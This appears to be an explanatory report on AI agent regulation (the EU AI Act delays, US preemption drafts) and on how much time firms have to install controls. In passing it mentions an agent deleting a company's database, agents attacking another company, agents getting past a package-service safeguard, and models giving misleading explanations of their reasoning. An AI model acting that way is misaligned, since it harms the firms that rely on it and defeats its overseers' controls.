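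One of the four real false alarms was about swine flu. In 1976, American officials feared a deadly epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. An early control can therefore cause harm even when officials have good reasons to use it.

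Hansen and Tickner found only 4 false alarms among 88 disputed warnings, which shows that critics had overstated the number of false alarms. That rate, about 5%, can't be assumed to apply to early warnings in general, because neither their list of disputed cases nor the agency's list of ignored warnings is a random sample. It therefore gives little indication of how often future warnings will be right, particularly for a technology as new as AI agents.

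Almost any comparison of laws passed before and after disasters is biased, because people remember disasters, and successful prevention usually leaves nothing to remember. Suppose that 40 new technologies will each cause a disaster unless rules prevent it. Legislators regulate 20 of them early, and the rules work in 15 cases. That leaves 25 disasters, 20 of them from technologies that had no rules. A historian who studies only the disasters will find that law was absent in 80% of them, although legislators acted early on half of the dangerous technologies.

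The second bias misleads people who study the early rules instead. They find 45 technologies with rules and no disaster, and can't easily tell the 15 where the rules worked from the 30 where nobody needed them, so supporters can credit the rules with all 45 and opponents with none. The main reason Americans know that Kelsey prevented a disaster is that other countries had sold thalidomide. If every country had refused it in 1960, people might remember her as an official who held up a useful sedative.

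### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI before disaster, and it shows that a law can take years to come into force even when it is proposed early. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The EU published the final text in July 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

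The Act took effect in stages, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the dates.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Eight bans, for example on social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
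| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The Act's most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, decides who can borrow money, or helps to control a surgical robot. Before selling such a system, a developer must go through a process meant to show that it is safe. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the amendment delayed them by 16 months. They will now start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

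The EU enacted the delay in just over eight months, about a fifth of the time it needed to write the original Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published its proposal on November 19, 2025, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Postponing a rule is easier than writing one, but the comparison suggests that some of the slowness people attribute to the pacing problem is a matter of priority, since EU institutions moved quickly when they faced a deadline.

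### Why Europe delayed the high-risk duties

The official reason is that companies did not yet have the means to comply. A developer that follows the EU's technical standards can presume that it meets the Act's requirements. Without those standards, it must interpret the requirements itself and may later find that it got them wrong. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, the European Parliament reports, they had published one standard, on quality management. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

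Legislators also wanted to help European business. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on member states' final vote, presents the changes as a step towards competitiveness and legal certainty, and traces them to reports on Europe's economy by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) likewise describes the aim as making compliance easier for companies while keeping the Act's benefits for safety and fundamental rights.

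The Commission first planned to start the duties once standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible date as a backstop. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that legislators replaced this mechanism with fixed dates. The original plan was a kind of triggered control, but its trigger was unrelated to how dangerous the systems had become. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they could arrive with most of the standards still missing, and the EU would then face the same choice again.

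Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and concludes that Brussels merely bought itself time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that many businesses find the EU's wider campaign to simplify its laws too slow and too complicated, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Both sides have a point about the delay. Any badly designed duties will be no better in December 2027, and people who apply for jobs and loans will go another 16 months without the protection of any well-designed ones.

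If a developer lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties for high-risk systems begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Developers update AI agents often, so many of these exemptions may not last. But the rule also gives developers a reason to delay significant changes, including ones that would make a system safer.

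The same amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, and this rule clearly did follow harm. According to the preamble, the spread of these apps had created "an urgent need" for a ban. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. Victims were easy to identify, and few people would defend the product. The EU needed about a year to ban this visible harm, but will have needed more than six to impose broad duties aimed at harms that many people had not yet seen. This comparison exaggerates the effect of visible harm, because a single ban is also much simpler to write and follow.

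### Whether the rules fit AI agents

The Commission wrote its proposal before agents were common. The Act's high-risk duties probably would not have covered the PocketOS coding agent that deleted a company's database, even if they had all applied in April 2026, because writing software for a car rental business is not among the Act's high-risk uses. They probably would not have covered the retailer's refund agent either. The Act decides what is high-risk largely by a system's purpose, but the danger from an agent depends at least as much on what it has permission to do.

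Where the law does apply, it relies on assumptions that agents weaken. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examine the AI Act, data protection law, and British rules for online platforms and financial services. They point out that an agent's user sets its goal, but the agent chooses how to reach it. Regulators have assumed that a company can predict and control the risks of its own activities, and explain afterwards what went wrong. A company that uses an agent may be unable to do any of these well.

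The law does not usually hold people responsible for everything a tool or a human representative does. Responsibility often depends on **foreseeability**, meaning whether they could have foreseen the risk, and on whether they took sensible precautions. If nobody could have predicted an agent's action, the company may have a defence, and the victim may have no one to hold responsible. This problem is limited because any company can foresee that its agent will sometimes make a serious mistake. Reed and colleagues argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions cannot be enough, and that companies must use technical means to restrict what it can do.

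The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Oversight works only if these people can see and understand what the system is doing, and have the authority and time to intervene. Agents make each of these conditions harder to meet. A model can give a plausible explanation of its reasoning that may not reflect what led to its action. Harm can also happen too fast for anyone to suspend the system, as when a database was lost in nine seconds.

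Legal duties can discourage oversight, because close monitoring and written risk records produce evidence that regulators can use against a company. The law could require detailed logs and also be more lenient with companies that report their own problems. Britain's data protection regulator already says it takes such reports into account.

Responsibility is also divided among the companies that supply an agent. Suppose a model's developer knows that the model tends to repeat a request when no confirmation arrives. A software firm builds the model into a refund agent and knows that the payment system is sometimes slow to confirm. The retailer using the agent knows only how many refunds its customers ask for. None of the three companies has all the facts needed to predict duplicate payments, although together they could predict them easily.

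The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models pass on some information, but that information has to be general because, as Reed and colleagues observe, a developer cannot be expected to predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. They want each company's responsibility to depend on what it knows and how far it can prevent harm, with the company that uses the agent still answering first to its regulator. Microsoft helped fund their research, but they recommend more duties for suppliers like Microsoft, so the funding is not a strong reason to distrust their conclusion.

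Under British rules introduced in 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as critical if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and submit to an annual review. Such a regime could cover AI developers once enough banks depend on their models. But many of these developers are American, and if every country and industry adds its own regime, a developer could face dozens of overlapping sets of rules.

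Enforcement may be slow even where the law is clear. If a national authority in the EU asks the Commission's AI Office to act on a system that only the office may supervise, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. That is about twice the 60 days that OpenAI's agents took to go from their first note on a message board to an attack on another company.

### Broad duties and detailed rules

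Legislators can try to keep law from becoming outdated by imposing a broad duty, such as treating customers fairly, and letting companies decide how to meet it. They can instead prescribe the steps companies must take. Each approach has an advantage for regulating AI agents, and their weaknesses appear at different times.

A broad legal duty can cover a technology that nobody had heard of when legislators wrote the law. The Dutch tax authority used an automated system that wrongly marked thousands of benefit claimants, many from minority groups, as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected that argument and, without needing a law about algorithms, held that an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for the results.

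A company can't always tell in advance what a broad duty requires. Regulators publish guidance and tend to treat companies that have followed it leniently. Reed and colleagues think this turns a strict duty to achieve an outcome into something closer to a duty of diligence. The duty's exact meaning may become clear only after someone suffers harm and a regulator or court decides the case, so even a duty already in force works partly as a remedial control.

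Detailed rules set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. A regulator can check whether a company ran a required test or filed a required document, but compliance is weak evidence of safety unless legislators chose the right tests. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns that prescriptive rules for new technologies risk "freezing early assumptions into law". The AI Act has already had this problem with deepfakes, which largely escaped its most demanding duties because they did not fit its high-risk categories.

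British law on online platforms has a similar gap. Its drafters assumed that people post content on a service and other people see it there. When users made illegal images with Grok, the chatbot connected with the social network X, the regulator Ofcom could investigate how X handled the risk of people seeing them there, but not how the separate Grok service created them.

Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation when it makes decisions that would once have called for reasonable human care. This is a workable starting point because judges and regulators already know how to assess people, but it does not account for scale. A clerk who handles 50 refunds a day and gets 0.2% of them wrong makes a mistake about once in ten days. An agent with the same error rate that handles 10,000 refunds a day makes 20 mistakes a day.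 A standard for agents therefore needs to limit total harm as well as the error rate.

The new European ban on nudification apps combines the two approaches fairly well. Developers may not sell systems intended to make such images. They also may not sell systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce them, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the amendment's preamble, safeguards can include filtering a system's output and should keep up with the best available methods. The ban targets a specific harm but allows precautions to improve without a new statute. A similar rule for agents might forbid companies from giving an agent the power to cause irreversible damage without adequate safeguards, and leave the choice of safeguards open. It would have applied to PocketOS, and lawmakers could have written it without predicting the nine-second deletion.

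### The United States

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, though legislators have introduced dozens of proposals in the two chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). States have passed their own laws, including California's SB 53, so a company may face different duties in different states. Many people in Congress want a single national standard to replace the state laws.

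In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published draft legislation that would override state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

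Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. This draft too would override state laws. The power to block a model resembles what Dario Amodei has asked for, and it would let the government act before release instead of suing afterwards, as California had to do with OpenAI.

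How much protection the public loses when Congress overrides state law depends on timing. If a working federal system replaces the state laws, companies get one set of rules and the public loses little. If the override begins at once but the federal government needs two years to hire staff and write regulations, the public could be less protected in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement is operating. Even a three-year override is long for AI, since a developer that releases a new generation of models every six months would release six in that time.

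The November midterm elections made a federal AI law more likely, but not certain. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of American AI law to survive the elections, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The drafts matter even if Congress passes none of them soon. In 1938 and 1962, Congress responded to disasters by passing bills that were already pending, though the 1962 bill was mostly about a different problem. If an AI agent causes a catastrophe next year, legislators will probably again pass whichever draft is available. The Senate's draft would let the government block dangerous models, while the House's would mainly override state laws.

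## How much time organisations have

A company that uses AI agents can limit and monitor them now, without waiting for Congress or the EU to pass laws. Many companies will be tempted to wait until they learn from an incident which controls they need. Whether they can safely do so depends on how fast their use of agents is growing and how long the controls take to install.

### Calculating the runway

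An organisation's runway is the time it has left before it must start work on its controls:

runway = time until exposure exceeds what the organisation can tolerate − time the controls take to install

A hypothetical firm has 100 agents, and the number doubles every four months. Its 20 supervisors can each keep track of 20 agents, so it can supervise 400. It will reach that limit after two doublings, in eight months. If better controls take five months to install, the firm has three months to start.

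Now suppose the firm waits for an incident before working on controls, and the incident comes in month six. Even if work starts that day, the controls aren't ready until month 11, when the firm has about 670 agents. By then it has been over its limit for three months, and 270 agents have no supervisor.

With steady exponential growth, the time until the limit is

doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present number)

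The table changes one of the firm's figures at a time.

| Change | Time until the limit | Time to install | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Agents double every two months | 4 months | 5 months | −1 month |
| Agents double every eight months | 16 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 40 supervisors instead of 20 | 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| Controls take three months | 8 months | 3 months | 5 months |

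A negative runway means the firm should already have started. Hiring more supervisors has diminishing returns. The first 20 would give the firm four more months, but the next four months would take another 40.

The firm might hope that a small incident will prompt it to act in time. Suppose a serious incident happens once in every 1,000 agent-months, where an agent-month is one agent running for a month. The chance of an incident in the first three months, while there is still time to respond, is about one in three. If the agents are ten times safer, the chance falls to 4%. Safer agents make an early warning less likely, so a firm can reach its limit without having had an incident or added new controls.

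Unlike a health authority in an epidemic, the firm can limit how many cases there could be. It could agree now to stop at 400 agents until the controls are working. This is a triggered control, and its threshold is easy to measure if the firm knows how many agents it has.

The number of agents is a crude measure of exposure, though. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes "autonomy creep", in which staff give agents extra permissions one at a time and nobody reviews what the permissions allow in combination. Exposure then rises even if the firm adds no agents. PocketOS, the startup whose coding agent deleted its database, had more exposure than it could tolerate with a single agent. For many firms, a better measure would be the number of agents that can do something irreversible, or the most money that all their agents together could lose in a day.

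Attitudes to permissions can change quickly. PYMNTS (2026) reports that in August 2025, 98.3% of the chief product officers it surveyed at large companies refused to give agents meaningful autonomy, but by November only 63.3% did. A drop that large in three months probably reflects a change of mood as much as a change of practice, but a firm that planned around the August figure would have greatly overestimated how long it had to prepare.

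### How many organisations use agents

Official statistics mostly count businesses that use any kind of AI, not just agents. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18% around the start of that period, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business.

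Britain's Office for National Statistics found that, among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, doubling roughly every 21 months. Only 10% of the businesses using AI used it extensively.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely with the question asked. ONS cites research in which senior executives reported AI use at about 78% of American firms, four times the Census Bureau's figure. Changes in a survey's wording can also look like growth in AI use. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) analysis, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025, but now asks about AI used in any business function.

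Most current figures on agents specifically come from companies that sell agents or advice about them. CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, surveyed 500 senior executives at large enterprises, and 65% said their organisations already used agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. It found that 74% expected at least moderate use of agents by 2027. Neither survey represents businesses in general.

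| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | A representative sample of US businesses | 17% to 20% use AI |
| ONS | UK businesses with ten or more employees | 35% use AI |
| CrewAI | 500 executives at large enterprises | 65% use agents |
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders involved in AI programmes | 74% expect at least moderate use of agents by 2027 |

An earlier government survey suggests that few ordinary firms had agents until recently. Technopolis Group helped to survey 3,500 British businesses in early 2025 and found that 16% used AI, with agents the least used type. Interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so the results do not show how much AI staff use without approval, according to DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*. Better figures for British finance may come soon, because the Bank of England's latest survey of AI in the industry covers agents,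 according to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026). That survey closed to responses on July 31.

Growth is even harder to measure. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that up to 40% of enterprise applications will include specialised agents by the end of 2026, compared with less than 5% in 2025. If the share reaches 40%, it will have doubled at least three times in under two years, or at least once every eight months. The invented firm's doubling time of four months is shorter, but one firm can easily grow faster than the market.

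A firm's own plans are probably a better guide than any of these figures. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared businesses' expectations of AI use with what they did six months later. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their expectations were much more accurate by late 2025, when just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months and just over 21% were.

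### How many have the controls

The evidence on readiness is weaker. Deloitte found that only 21% of respondents thought their organisation had a mature system for governing agents. According to Deloitte, the others lack controls such as clear limits on agents' decisions, real-time monitoring and full records of agents' actions. But the 21% figure doesn't show how many organisations have a list of their agents or could stop one. Respondents also judged their own employers, and Deloitte has a commercial interest in firms feeling unprepared.

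Chatterjee writes that organisations often can't produce a complete list of their agents, because individual teams deploy them without anyone keeping count, and that some have a kill switch, a way to halt an agent at once, that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. This is one expert's opinion, without figures, but the ONS results make the first claim plausible. In Britain, 55% of employees use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses report using it, and larger businesses are much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they use it.

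Many organisations currently rely on people to check what agents do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* cites a survey by the software company Dynatrace in which large enterprises reported that people verified 69% of agents' decisions. About half of their agent projects were still trials. If the number of decisions quadrupled, as it would in eight months at the invented firm, reviewers who were already fully occupied could check only about 17%. A firm whose agents seem well supervised during a trial may therefore be checking only a small share of their decisions a year later, even if it keeps all its reviewers.

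### Several deadlines at once

Model upgrades can create deadlines, as can growth in the number of agents. A supplier may replace the model behind an agent with a more capable one. According to METR's measurements, reproduced by Reid and colleagues, the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time were ones that take a person a few seconds in 2019 and one to several hours by 2026. After an upgrade, an agent may work for longer before anyone looks at the result, and the firm's tests of the old model may no longer apply.

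New legal duties take effect on fixed dates, such as December 2027 for most high-risk systems in the EU, while software flaws appear without warning. The table adds both to the invented firm's plans. Its figures are made up, except for the EU date.

| Deadline | Time left | Time to prepare | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's next model | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Limit on supervision | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
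| EU high-risk duties | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| Next serious software flaw | Unknown | 1 day with a list of systems, longer without one | Unknown |

The smallest runway determines when the firm must start, but the firm can miss a deadline even if every runway is positive. If one team has to do the first three jobs in turn, the work will take 14 months and the firm will meet its legal duties two months late. To avoid this, it needs a second team or one piece of work that meets two deadlines. For example, a good log of agents' actions might help with both supervision and legal duties.

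### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The shortest deadline is often the time between the announcement of a software flaw and its first use by attackers. In October 2026, organisations had no such time for two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, because attackers used them before they were announced. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. AI helped people find them, and although they were not specific to AI agents, agents also depend on ordinary software.

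The PHP security team took a long time to begin repairing one flaw. A developer noticed the first signs of it in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and every possible repair risked breaking other software. The team made decisions by consensus, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and says that the team is moving to majority decisions.

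On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the cause of that flaw, and Calif showed that attackers could use it. The Foundation made the repair its top security priority that day, but it still took 71 days.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the flaw |
| October 17 | Somebody tries to exploit a flaw on a decoy server run by Amazon |
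| October 20, 15:00 UTC | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin circulating online |
| October 21, 02:00 UTC | Amazon finds the first code for exploiting the flaws |
| October 21, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the repairs |
| October 25 | A security firm finds signs that an attacker has taken over 25 servers |
| October 26 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaws as under attack |

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects statements from Amazon and others that give several of these dates. Amazon could not tell whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems, but an organisation that began responding when the fixes came out was four days behind the first known attacker and 12 hours behind the first exploit code.

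On the evening of October 20, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) advised organisations to identify their PHP applications, get ready to install the repairs, and consider disconnecting anything they couldn't repair at once. Organisations could have taken all of these steps without technical details, which CERT-EU didn't yet have. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent October 21 working out whether they used PHP at all, which they could have looked up in an up-to-date list of their applications.

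The researchers and the Foundation arranged for the largest web hosts to receive the repairs before the public did. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits this arrangement with helping to prevent a wave of attacks, though he also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. It isn't possible to tell how much each contributed. According to one explanation that Tsai relays, the flaws were hard to exploit because an attack depends on reaching the same part of a server's memory twice, which is feasible on a quiet test machine but difficult on a busy one.

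Organisations face such deadlines repeatedly. The PHP security team published 15 flaws between July 1 and mid-October, about one a week, and reviewed more than 100 other reports that were duplicates, invalid or impossible to reproduce. Arghire (2026) reported on November 19, in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, that PHP had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October fix. An organisation that takes three weeks to respond to each serious flaw could still be dealing with one when the next arrives.

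### Which controls take longest

The invented firm's five months cover controls that take very different lengths of time. Few people have measured these times for agents, so the table gives estimates, with the nearest evidence for each.

| Time | Controls | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Revoke unused access, lower spending caps, install a supplier's repair | CISA gave federal agencies three days to install the PHP repairs |
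| Weeks | List all agents and their permissions, record their actions in one place | Finding PHP alone took many operators a day |
| Two to six months | Repair a shared system, build and test ways to stop agents, hire specialists | The main PHP repair took 71 days |
| Six months or more | Redesign workflows, retrain staff | Most large companies have yet to redesign jobs around AI |

The evidence is best for controls that organisations can put in place quickly. Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, reports that CISA listed the flaws on a Monday evening and told civilian agencies to repair them by Thursday. CISA evidently considered three days feasible, though the order doesn't prove that every agency complied. In July 2026, OpenAI also took about a day to put a replacement package service in place, but agents got past it two days later.

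The estimate of "weeks" for an inventory is a judgement. PHP is a single product with a recognisable name, whereas an agent may be a feature of other software or an experiment on one employee's account. Chatterjee puts the inventory first because everything else depends on it. For example, a firm can't revoke the permissions of an agent it doesn't know about. He then recommends sorting agents' actions by how serious and reversible they are, and not giving any agent more authority until there is a tested way to stop it. He also wants firms to rehearse failures and time their response, which would replace some of these guesses with measurements.

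Hiring takes months even for an organisation that knows what it needs. The PHP Foundation set up a security team in May 2026, and two more specialists joined in July and September. ONS reports that about 18% of British businesses with 100 to 249 employees said a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI.

Changing how people work probably takes the longest. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites Deloitte's finding that 84% of companies had not redesigned roles around AI, although about three-quarters planned to use agents within two years. These figures show how much work remains but not how long it will take. Chatterjee believes most organisations are "years of architectural discipline" away from being able to say what their agents can do. If he is right, five months is optimistic for a large company, and the invented firm's runway is already negative.

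These differences largely determine whether a firm can wait for an incident before acting. If an incident happens in month six, the invented firm has two months before it reaches its limit. In that time it can revoke access, lower its caps, list its agents and improve its logs, but it can't retrain its staff. A firm should therefore start the slowest controls first, even though the quick ones give protection sooner.

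Quick controls can also give the firm more time to put slow ones in place. If it finds that 25 of its 100 agents do nothing useful and switches them off, it will have almost ten months before it reaches 400 agents, instead of eight. Switching off 50 would give it 12 months.

### Organisations that depend on suppliers

Small organisations seldom build their own agents. The ONS finds that British industries most commonly adopt AI by using free tools or buying software. Yet among businesses that use AI, 17% of those with fewer than ten employees use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more.

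Larger firms depend on suppliers too. In the Bank of England's survey of 118 firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), outside suppliers accounted for a third of all uses of AI. The share was 17% two years earlier, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports from the same survey that nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood their systems.

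A supplier's delays shorten its customer's runway. Suppose a shop wants an agent it bought from a supplier to start paying refunds in two months, but the supplier promises detailed logs in six. If the shop thinks refunds are unsafe without logs, its runway is minus four months, no matter how fast its own staff work. It can postpone the agent's refunds, cap them at an amount it can afford to lose, or find another supplier.

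But suppliers can also cut the installation time to almost nothing. The web host DreamHost installed the PHP repairs across its entire network, so its customers did not have to. Whittaker expects organisations that run PHP on their own servers to be patching for some time. A small firm with no technical staff may be safer with a good supplier than with full control of a system it can't maintain.

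The firm can set up several useful controls within days, without the supplier's help. It can give the agent its own account with few permissions, ask its bank to limit payments from that account, and keep a backup that the agent can't reach. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends treating an agent's authority as something its owner can withdraw when the agent's behaviour or circumstances change. A small firm could do this by issuing access that expires every month, so that a forgotten agent loses its access automatically.

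The firm has to ask its suppliers about the rest. Chatterjee suggests asking every AI supplier what its system can do without approval and what can restrain it. Other useful questions would be how much notice the supplier gives before changing the model, and whether the customer can stop the agent at night without calling anyone. A small customer can rarely negotiate these terms, but it can use the answers to choose between suppliers.

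An organisation can't hand responsibility for AI to its supplier, at least in finance. Burges Salmon describes a global survey which found that financial firms and their suppliers still disagree about who is accountable when AI goes wrong, although the established regulatory standard holds the firms liable. An organisation also can't apply every control alone. Reid and colleagues point out that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation can control.

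### Whether early controls waste money

An organisation that acts early may pay for controls it never needs, or that soon go out of date. The PHP flaws gave this view some support. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. The mass attacks they feared did not follow. Critics were already questioning the warnings by October 27, when *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reported that some attacks had succeeded. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

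Some organisations probably took precautions they didn't need. Taking a website down for a day is expensive, and most of those sites might have been safe. But organisations had to install the repairs anyway, and preparing to do so a day early cost very little. An attacker also took over 25 servers, so the flaws were dangerous to somebody.

The objectors' strongest evidence on agents is another Gartner forecast, that companies will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Suppose a control for one project costs $100,000 to build now or $150,000 to add later, and the project has a 40% chance of being cancelled before then. Waiting is cheaper, at $90,000 on average, because the firm pays nothing for the control if the project is cancelled. On construction costs alone, building early would save money only if adding the control later cost at least two-thirds more. Deloitte thinks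 adding oversight later is likely to be slower and costlier, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

Including harm changes the comparison. If the project has a 5% chance of losing $500,000 while the firm waits, the expected cost of waiting rises by $25,000, and the early control becomes cheaper by $15,000. A firm can also reduce that expected loss by keeping the project small and its permissions narrow until the project is clearly going to survive.

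The calculation also applies only to a control that serves one project. An inventory, a common log, separate backups and a tested procedure for revoking access serve all of a firm's agents, so they keep most of their value when the firm cancels one project or changes its model. For example, some organisations had to install new PHP repairs within a month because an October repair was incomplete, but any that had listed their PHP systems in October did not have to search for them again in November.
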